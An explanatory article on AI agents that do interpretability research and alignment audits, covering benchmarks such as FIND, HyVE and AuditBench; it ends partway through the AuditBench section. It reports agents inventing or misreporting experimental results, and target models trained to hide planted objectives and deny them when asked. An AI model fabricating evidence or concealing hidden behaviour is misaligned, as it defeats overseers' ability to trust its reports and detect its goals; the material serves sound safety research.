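# AI agents that do interpretability research, and how their findings are checked

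## What interpretability agents are and why their findings need checking

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments on the internals of another AI model, runs them using tools, and reports its conclusions. The model it studies is the target model. A finding is one of these conclusions, together with the evidence the agent offers for it. Until about 2023, people did most of this work by hand. They guessed what some part of a network did, designed and ran a test, and revised the guess. Auditing agents, a related kind of system, search a whole model for hidden or unwanted behaviour.

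These agents do mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Behavioural tests can't fully show what a model has learned, because two models can give the same answers by different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs, and some models recognise a test and behave differently during it. Studying the computations directly might reveal what these tests miss, but a large model has far too many parts for people to examine one by one, which is the main argument for automating the work.

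### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and updates those numbers through a stack of layers. The list at each position is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from it and add their results back. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position and often supply facts learned in training. Because components only add to the stream, the stream after any layer equals the token's original numbers plus everything added so far, so researchers can ask what one head or one MLP layer contributed.

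An MLP layer consists of many neurons, and a neuron's output on a given token is its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that tend to correspond to one concept or pattern. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits internal activity into many features. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active on any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The SAE doesn't label its features, so a person or another model has to look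 at the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, even a two-layer transformer can predict C, and doing so takes two attention heads. A "previous-token" head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the final B, an "induction" head finds that position and copies its token, C.

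### The standard tools

Some tools only observe the model. An attention pattern is a grid of weights that shows how much each position draws on every other. For the induction head above, the grid shows a heavy weight from the final B to C. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns internal numbers into word predictions, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In a twelve-layer model, it might show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranking first only at the end. Neither tool establishes that the model uses the information it shows, because a network can carry information that no later component uses.

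Other tools change a model's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert one MLP layer's output from "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If *M* measures performance (say, the lead of the right answer over a wrong one), the component's effect is *M* on the normal run minus *M* on the patched run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. Ablating induction heads in a small model makes it worse at picking up patterns from earlier in the text. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, and researchers have used it to make models more or less likely to refuse requests.

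Interventions give stronger evidence than observation, but they seldom explain a behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Models also often have redundant pathways that perform the same function.

### From labelling neurons to running experiments

The first large attempt to hand this work to a language model was *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 received pieces of text with a neuron's activations marked and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4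 can explain the workings of AI* reproduced one such label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". This is one-shot labelling, in which the language model explains fixed experimental results in a single pass and does not choose any experiments.

The method scaled well enough for OpenAI to release explanations for all 307,200 neurons with its post of the same title, though it judged GPT-4's explanations worse than human-written ones. The post also reports a step towards agents, in which scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation and then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them.

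An agent takes that step repeatedly and decides for itself what to try. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software executes the commands it writes, returns the results, and lets it choose the next command until it decides to stop. (The phrase "agentic interpretability" also has a different meaning, due to Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*: a model helps a person understand it through conversation.)

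Such agents began with the "automated interpretability agent" that Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FIND*. They built the agent from an off-the-shelf language model and gave it one command, which ran a hidden function on inputs the agent chose. FIND is also the name of their benchmark of such functions. The researchers wrote the functions themselves, so they knew the correct description of each one. The benchmark contains 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 that manipulate strings of letters, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model. Some of these imitations respond to a concept, as a neuron might, and others apply a factual rule, such as naming a country's capital.

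In one published run of this loop, the hidden function responded to words about road transport. A GPT-4 agent first tested six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its next batch included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (near zero), so it tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing. After a last round with motorcycles, scooters, helicopters, submarines and spaceships, the agent concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is close, and much better than a guess from the first six words, but it is slightly too broad, because trains also travel on the ground and the agent had already seen "train" score low.

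For numeric and string functions, the agent wrote code as well as a description, and the researchers tested the code against the original function. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another system's answers, scored the verbal descriptions. It read each description and picked which of three examples matched it, so a useless description would score about 0.33. The researchers preferred this to asking a model whether two descriptions agreed, because GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer. On a sample of functions, the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human graders' scores.

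By these measures the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4's code passed on 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. The verbal scores on the imitation components make for an interesting comparison with one-shot labelling:

| What GPT-4 worked from | Concept functions | Factual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten fixed examples, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
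| The ten examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The agent working alone did much worse on concepts than a single pass over fixed examples. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to narrow search, because agents tended to start with words like "apple" or "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnids. The ten fixed examples also gave a strong hint, because two came from a list of words people had matched to the hidden concept. Experiments clearly helped only on factual rules, and only once the agent had a sensible starting point.

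These results are for 2023 models and don't measure what current agents can do. The benchmark was easier than the real task in that every function had a known answer, but it also gave the agent less to work with, since the agent could only feed in inputs and read outputs and couldn't look inside the function. MAIA, an agent from MIT CSAIL that writes its experiments as Python programs, followed in 2024. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues had described agents that use probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations), SAEs, circuit discovery and model editing as the investigation requires.

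### Three questions for a checker

As Gordon (2024) explains in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, MIT's account of the FIND work, researchers have no true labels for the components of a real network to grade a description against. A person who receives an agent's finding has to ask separately whether the claim is true, whether the reported experiment happened and supports the claim, and whether the agent missed anything important.

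An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose a target model correctly completes sentences such as "Anna gave the keys to Tom, so the keys now belong to". An agent reports that one attention head, the fifth in layer 9, copies the recipient's name. As evidence, it reports that when it ablated the head on 50 such sentences, the number of correct answers fell from 48 to 12.

The claim could be false even though the agent ran exactly this experiment and overlooked no other component. The recipient was the last person named in all 50 sentences, so the head may just copy the last name. The result supports both explanations equally, but the agent never tested the second. It could have done so with a sentence like "Tom got the keys from Anna, so the keys now belong to", where a head that copies the last name would push the model towards "Anna" instead of "Tom".

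Alternatively, the claim that the head copies the recipient's name may be true and complete, but the reported experiment never took place. The agent's code may have crashed and the agent filled in plausible numbers, or a numbering error may have made the code ablate the wrong head, one in layer 8. In either case, the report is not evidence for the claim. This matters because the agent's other reports may look just as convincing and be wrong.

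In FIND, Schwettmann and colleagues recorded agents both inventing results and misreporting real ones. Llama-2, a weaker model than GPT-4, often made up outputs without running the function. For a function that responded to journalism, it reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car", neither of which it had measured, and concluded that the function was about physical objects. A GPT-4 agent made a subtler error on a numeric function. Its tests showed the output falling steeply between 5 and 8, but its report placed the fall between −6 and 0. A grader who saw only the final description would know that it was wrong, but would need the transcript (the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results) to see where the agent went wrong.

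Finally, the claim could be true and the experiment sound, but the report could still leave out what a reader most needs to know. For example, the same head might also copy passwords from earlier in a conversation. The 50 sentences about keys would not reveal this, and a safety team that read the report would think the head was harmless.

FIND included a direct test for omissions of this kind. Some of its factual rules had a built-in exception, such as a function that names the capital of any country outside South America and returns "undefined" for the rest. The agents almost always missed the exception. Gordon quotes Rott Shaham's explanation that they probably sampled too little in the irregular regions. The failure barely lowered the automatic score, because only two of the ten test examples fell under the exception. Descriptions of rules with exceptions even scored slightly higher than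 descriptions of rules without them.

The three questions require different checks. Rerunning the agent's code will usually settle whether an experiment happened. Checking whether a claim is true requires either an answer known in advance or new tests that the agent did not choose. The search for omissions has no natural stopping point, even for human researchers. Barez and colleagues give an example involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

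## How an agent investigates one part of a model

An interpretability agent that studies a single neuron, feature or attention head works in a loop. It runs the target model on some inputs, records what the component does, and forms a hypothesis about the component's role. It then designs a test whose result should depend on whether the hypothesis is true, and writes and runs the code for that test. Finally, it accepts the hypothesis, revises it and repeats the loop, or stops because its budget has run out. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. For example, the agent may form a good hypothesis but choose a test that can't refute it, or design a good test but write code that crashes before producing a result.

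### The prototype

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, which ran this loop on neurons in vision models. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote short Python programs that called a small set of tools. One tool fetched the 15 images in a large photo collection that most strongly activated a neuron. Others generated images from text or edited existing ones, so MAIA could check whether a neuron that responded to a bow tie on a pet also responded to one on a child. To limit confirmation bias, the researchers also let MAIA ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which had not seen the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

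Real neurons have no known correct descriptions, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote prompts for new images, and another copy of it picked the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated those images and measured the neuron's response. If a description is good, the best-fitting images should activate the neuron much more than the worst-fitting ones. Across 100 neurons from each of three models, MAIA's descriptions did better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images. Human experts with the same tools described a quarter of the neurons, and their descriptions were clearly better than MAIA's on one model and about as good on the other two.

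The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash in the picture. Human judges saw the true label beside two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to a human expert's in 53%. These figures compare the methods but don't measure what share of the neurons MAIA described correctly.

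Rott Shaham and colleagues report two main failures. The image tools sometimes ignored instructions, and the faulty images misled MAIA. More seriously, MAIA sometimes generated one image that activated the neuron more than any real photo had, then stopped and wrote a label that fitted only that image. In their example, MAIA wrote a far too specific description based on a single underwater scene. MAIA's instructions may have encouraged this, because they were to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than before. An agent that follows this rule literally would ignore a low activation on an image it expected to activate the neuron, even though that result is the most likely to expose a wrong hypothesis.

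### Finding a feature and then describing it

MAIA described neurons that someone had already chosen. Choosing which features to describe is a large part of the work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since one SAE can have more than 100,000 features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two coupled loops, one for finding features and one for explaining them.

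The finding loop starts with texts sorted into groups, for example by language. It records how strongly every feature responds to every text and looks for features that are more active in one group than in the rest. Because it tests thousands of features at once, it applies a statistical correction for differences that arise by chance. It also discards features whose activity differs only slightly between groups. A judge model then screens the remaining candidates. In a search for features specific to language families, between 0.2% and 4% of candidates passed this screening.

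The explaining loop starts with one surviving feature and a first description of it. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs the target model on all of them. It then scores the description on seven measures. Some compare the feature's activity on the two sets of texts, and others are a language model's judgments of how well the description fits the examples. The agent uses the weakest scores to revise the description. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the leading description no longer changes and new texts reveal no more counterexamples. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things.

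A one-shot label described one feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent added that the texts were in informal French, which the first label had missed.

The overall results are harder to interpret because each one-shot label was compared with up to four revised descriptions. If all five were equally good, one of the revised ones would rank first about 80% of the time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the one-shot label for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Against that 80% baseline, Gemini and Claude did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse.

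The scores also depend heavily on which test texts the agent happens to write. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature mean almost the same thing. On the texts written for one, the feature was 2.24 standard deviations more active when it was supposed to fire than when it wasn't, but on the texts written for the other, it was 0.72 standard deviations less active.

Better evidence comes from a model whose neurons other researchers had already studied by hand. They had spent about a day finding four neurons that help close quotation marks in Python code. The finding loop picked out two of the four in under two minutes. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so comparing the two kinds of quotes could not have revealed it.

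Neither loop has to change anything inside the target model. Interventions are available on request, but by default they don't affect how descriptions are ranked. In one demonstration, the agent pushed the model's activity away from a feature it had found for hazardous content. The model became less likely to refuse one dangerous request, while its refusal of an unrelated request and its ordinary answers stayed the same. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces a later agent, DAFI, that makes interventions part of the loop. DAFI can vary the strength and position of an intervention, check which output words become more or less likely, and revise its description accordingly.

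The difference matters because a stronger observational signal need not mean a larger effect under intervention, which is the general point of *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *SAEScientist-Bench*, which tested ten agents built on newer models. Each agent had to find the best feature for a concept such as "Portuguese text" among 131,072 candidates, by writing texts and reading the activations. The researchers then scored its choice in two ways that bear on this point:

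| | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the concept from similar texts (0–100) | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Makes the model produce the concept when steered (0–100) | 31.47 | 57.75 |

The second gap probably makes the agents look worse at causal work than they are. They had no steering tool during the search, so they chose features by observation, but the benchmark graded them on intervention. Some of the expert choices, by contrast, came from a public list of features already known to steer well.

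Agents also made errors when they had the tools they needed. For the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested the same sentence in three languages. But the feature it submitted had scored higher on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), which was enough to rule it out. Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. Opus 5 did much better on the concept "cat". One candidate feature responded strongly to sentences about cats, but Opus 5 also tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter" and found that the feature responded strongly to both. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters c-a-t and rejected it.

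### HyVE and circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". The agent receives a circuit that someone has already located and a few examples of the target model's inputs and outputs. It must explain what each component does and what task the whole circuit performs. HyVE requires the agent to plan a causal test of every hypothesis.

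To grade the explanations, the researchers built a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. It contains 84 small circuits with 163 annotated components, about two per circuit on average and ten at most. The correct answers are known because each target model is a transformer compiled from a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Each variable in the program corresponds to a known component of the transformer.

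Compiled transformers have very unnatural weights, so an earlier project, InterpBench, trained transformers with more realistic weights to copy them. The training pushes each component to play the same causal role as its compiled counterpart and penalises influence from components outside the circuit. This let Khan and colleagues trace each trained component back to a line of the program and write down its role. They didn't use published circuits, which would have been easier to obtain, because an agent might remember the published explanation.

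InterpBench's known circuits are reliable, though the trained models do not copy them perfectly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these circuits by replacing the signals from everything outside each circuit. With those signals replaced, the model still gave its original answer between 97.33% and 100% of the time.

#### A worked example

One of the programs, `frac_prevs`, computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are the letter "x". For the input c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3.

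The circuit has two components. The MLP in the first layer, L0_MLP, processes each token separately and writes a signal *b* into the residual stream, where *b* is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the next layer, L1H2, then averages these signals over all the positions so far. An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, so if L1H2 gives each of the first *t* positions the same weight, 1/*t*, its output is (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₜ)/t, the running fraction of "x" tokens.

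In HyVE, an agent investigates the components one at a time. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, began on L0_MLP by writing a plan for what to observe. HyVE doesn't allow interventions at this stage. The agent recorded the component's outputs for the tokens "x", "c", "a" and "b". The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of one another. The agent then proposed that L0_MLP detects whether a token is "x".

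The agent used activation patching to test whether L0_MLP is a detector for "x". It replaced the component's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and did the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the rest of the model should behave as if the token had changed. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99 on a normalised scale, close to a complete switch, so the agent accepted the hypothesis.

If the test had failed, HyVE would have sent the agent back to the hypothesis step with a note of the rejected claim. The agent gets up to three hypotheses for each component and up to five attempts at running code in each stage. Its instructions tell it to prefer rejecting a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous. After working through every component, the agent sees a list of five role tags. It gives each component one tag, writes a sentence on each component's role, and describes the overall task. It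 doesn't see the tags earlier because they might narrow its hypotheses.

The second component is harder to describe. One description of L1H2 correctly stated that the head combines the signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to the positions containing "x". If it did, the head's average could not serve as the answer. For the input c, x, a, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would give 1/2 at the last position, but the correct output is 1/3. The description earned half marks.

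Khan and colleagues also describe a plan for testing L1H2 that would not have caught this mistake. The agent proposed to replace the head's output with its average value and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. It would become less accurate under either account, because the head computes the fraction in both. A more useful test would flip the "x" signal at one earlier position. With equal weights, the output at position *t* should change by exactly 1/*t*, whichever position the agent flips. If the head favoured "x", the change would usually differ from 1/*t*.

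### Where the loop breaks

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The first two rows of the table come from human ratings of 17 components, and the rest come from the full benchmark.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from the observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan really tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
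| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

For each of the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. The hypotheses could still be false, but the agents seldom just made up a role for the part they were studying.

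The plans were weaker. One agent proposed that an MLP in a circuit that detects spam keywords gathers information from earlier tokens. It planned to alter the MLP's output at the spam words, ablate one neuron, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not where the information came from. The exact scores for plans are somewhat uncertain because the two human raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judge models that scored every plan in the benchmark also ranked GPT-5.4 clearly first and Qwen last, so those two placements are probably right.

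GPT-5.4 benefited less from its plans than it should have, because 48% of its attempts to run code ended in an error. Most errors across the four models were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, or positions off by one because the agent didn't count the marker at the start of every sequence. The agent can retry after an error, but GPT-5.4 still ended with more unresolved components than Claude or Gemini.

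When a component remains unresolved, HyVE keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on. However, the agent's instructions for the final summary state that all components have been validated, so someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake a tentative explanation for a tested result. Khan and colleagues themselves recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

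The accuracy figures also overstate how well the agents choose tags. Three of the five tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads, and the agent knows which type of component it is tagging. Tagging every MLP as a "mapper" and every attention head as an "aggregator", the most common tag for each, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The best agent reached 79%. The task descriptions are weak evidence that the agent understood the mechanism, because it can often work out the task from the example inputs and outputs. HyVE instructs it to trust the examples if they conflict with its account of the components. The role description scores are the most informative of the three measures, and no model scored above 0.59.

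Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to see what each contributes. Without the observation stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 75% to 57% for Claude and from 83% to 73% for Gemini. Without the testing stage, it fell to 65% for Claude and 69% for Gemini. GPT-5.4's share dropped by only 3 or 4 points in each case, which could be noise, since its score on a smaller set of circuits varied by about as much between runs. Testing therefore seems to improve the answers when the agent can carry it out, but agents that skip it still get most tasks right.

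### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's models are small, and every component in its circuits has a function. To try HyVE on an ordinary language model, Khan and colleagues used a circuit for adding three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=", which other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B. They selected ten components and used their own interventions to determine reference roles. Some of the heads carry one of the numbers to the final position, where the model produces the answer. Four of the ten components are decoys. Their output seems to indicate the answer when read with the logit lens, but the model adds as well, or almost as well, without them.

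| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude revised its explanation of one attention head, L16H1, after a test contradicted it. The head attends mostly to the third number, C, so Claude first proposed that it is one of the main heads carrying C. The attention pattern alone gave no reason to drop this hypothesis, but Claude rejected it after ablating the head and finding that the model's accuracy did not fall. It then proposed that L16H1 is a backup that matters only when two stronger heads are missing. When Claude ablated all three heads, accuracy fell further than when it ablated only the two stronger ones. This agrees with the researchers' own measurements, in which removing L16H1 after the other two cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

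Gemini often made the opposite mistake and treated a signal that accompanies the answer as a cause of it. This mistake is easy to make with the MLP in layer 31, one of the decoys. The logit lens shows the correct answer among the top five candidates in its output 57% of the time, but removing the MLP lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Gemini had written the most accurate task descriptions on the benchmark, so its high score there did not carry over to a larger model. The case covers only ten components of one circuit, so it can't establish which model is best at this work in general. But it does show that the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell the components that matter from those that only seem to, which is a common difficulty in real models.

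### Why a correct description can still be weak evidence

HyVE requires a causal test, which agents often skip when no procedure is prescribed. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model HyVE used. Claude Code had the same information as HyVE but no prescribed steps. It made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the target model.

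Despite this, Claude Code described the task correctly in 77% of cases, the same rate as HyVE. Its untested answers were therefore just as good on average for someone who only wants to know what the circuit computes, but its role tags and descriptions were worse.

Average accuracy can be calculated here only because the benchmark has an answer key. On a real model, the agent can report a lucky guess and a wrong guess with equal confidence and support them with the same kind of observations. If the agent had run a test that could have disproved its claim, readers would have some reason to believe that particular claim. Without such a test, they have to rely on how often the agent is right in general, and the Llama case suggests that this can vary greatly between kinds of model.

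*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence can support. Suppose activity in a layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may help produce the refusal, or something earlier in the model may cause both the activity and the refusal. Both explanations fit the same observations, so telling them apart requires changing the layer's activity and checking whether the model's refusals change.

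An intervention can separate them, but it shows only what happened when the agent made a certain change on the inputs it tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing a layer leads to more refusals, this does not establish that the agent has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes showing the effect of a manipulation from explaining how the unaltered model works. Its example is that an SAE rebuilds a model's activity imperfectly, so a researcher who edits one feature and inserts the rebuilt version also introduces the rebuilding error. To isolate the effect of the edit, the researcher has to add back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

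The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's signal. Whether an agent uses zeros, an average or the signal from another input, the remaining components receive inputs they might never receive in normal use. To measure how much this can distort a conclusion, Geng and colleagues made many pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They checked how often the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers got the better score on the usual measure, which is how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. On a task that involves comparing years, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs when they used signals from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. Part of this difference arises because they also used signals from other inputs to decide which circuit was worse. Even so, an agent's statement that "ablation supported the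 hypothesis" is incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the signal.

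## How auditing agents search a whole model for hidden behaviour

An auditing agent often starts without knowing what kind of problem to look for. Its answer is hard to grade on an ordinary model, because no one has a complete list of what the model does. Researchers get around this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a target model to have a particular hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

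*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, played by four teams of human researchers. The target model's planted objective was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. This objective produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the same game, gives as examples putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Some of the habits had never been rewarded in training. To win, a team had to identify the objective behind all the habits, and noticing individual habits was not enough. Three of the four teams succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

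Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few of them for reliable statistics. An agent can start the same game from the same blank state as many times as researchers like, which lets them measure whether a new tool helps it win more often.

### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025, Anthropic presented three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents do different jobs and start with different amounts of information.

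| Agent | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human game, using chat, training data and interpretability tools | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooled runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write and run a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described | 88% of runs told models with and without the behaviour apart |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations with a model and bring out anything worrying | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

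The evaluation builder is given a description of the behaviour to test for, so its 88% does not measure how often it discovers hidden behaviours. It does poorly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, which account for most of its failures, and is close to reliable on the rest. The red-teaming agent searches without a description, but it found its seven behaviours by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

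The investigator's main weakness was that it fixated on early hypotheses. This is a problem when one objective causes dozens of habits. An agent that first notices the chocolate, for example, might spend the rest of its run testing the model's views on food. A new run can start from a different clue, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Combining the findings also puts seemingly unrelated habits side by side, which should make it easier to see that they need a common explanation.

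The improvement is less impressive than it looks. If each run succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. A rate of 42% with many runs therefore suggests either that the runs tended to fail for the same reasons, or that the outer loop sometimes received the right answer and didn't select it.

Anthropic also used the same game to develop the investigator and to run its final test. The researchers took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to that game, but they warn that its results may be unrepresentative. Tools and instructions that happened to suit this one target model would raise the agent's score without making it better at auditing other models. The agents also struggled to keep track of long investigations in ways that people don't, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would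 help a human auditor.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models instead of one. The team planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. For instance, one model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

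The four versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they taught the model to hide it. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had displayed the behaviour. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker method showed the model answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

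The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told to find the planted behaviour. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool results, and then narrowed its findings to ten guesses. A judge model checked whether any of the ten matched the planted behaviour.

The researchers compared 13 tool settings. In the default setting, the agent could only chat with the target model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each of the other 12 settings added one tool. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 11,648 runs.

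Seven of the added tools were "black-box", meaning they need no access to the target's internals. Prefilling forces the target's answer to begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format so that the target continues a piece of text. Each of these three also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results together. The seventh tool gave the agent reports from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations with a model.

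The other five tools used the model's internals. They were SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
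| None (default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In their earlier summary of March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues put the default rate at about 37%.

The default agent rarely identified the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, because that model acts normally unless the user seems to work at Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling, a black-box tool, made the model write users' messages, including some from people who said they worked there. The agent then claimed to work there too and saw the difference in treatment. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

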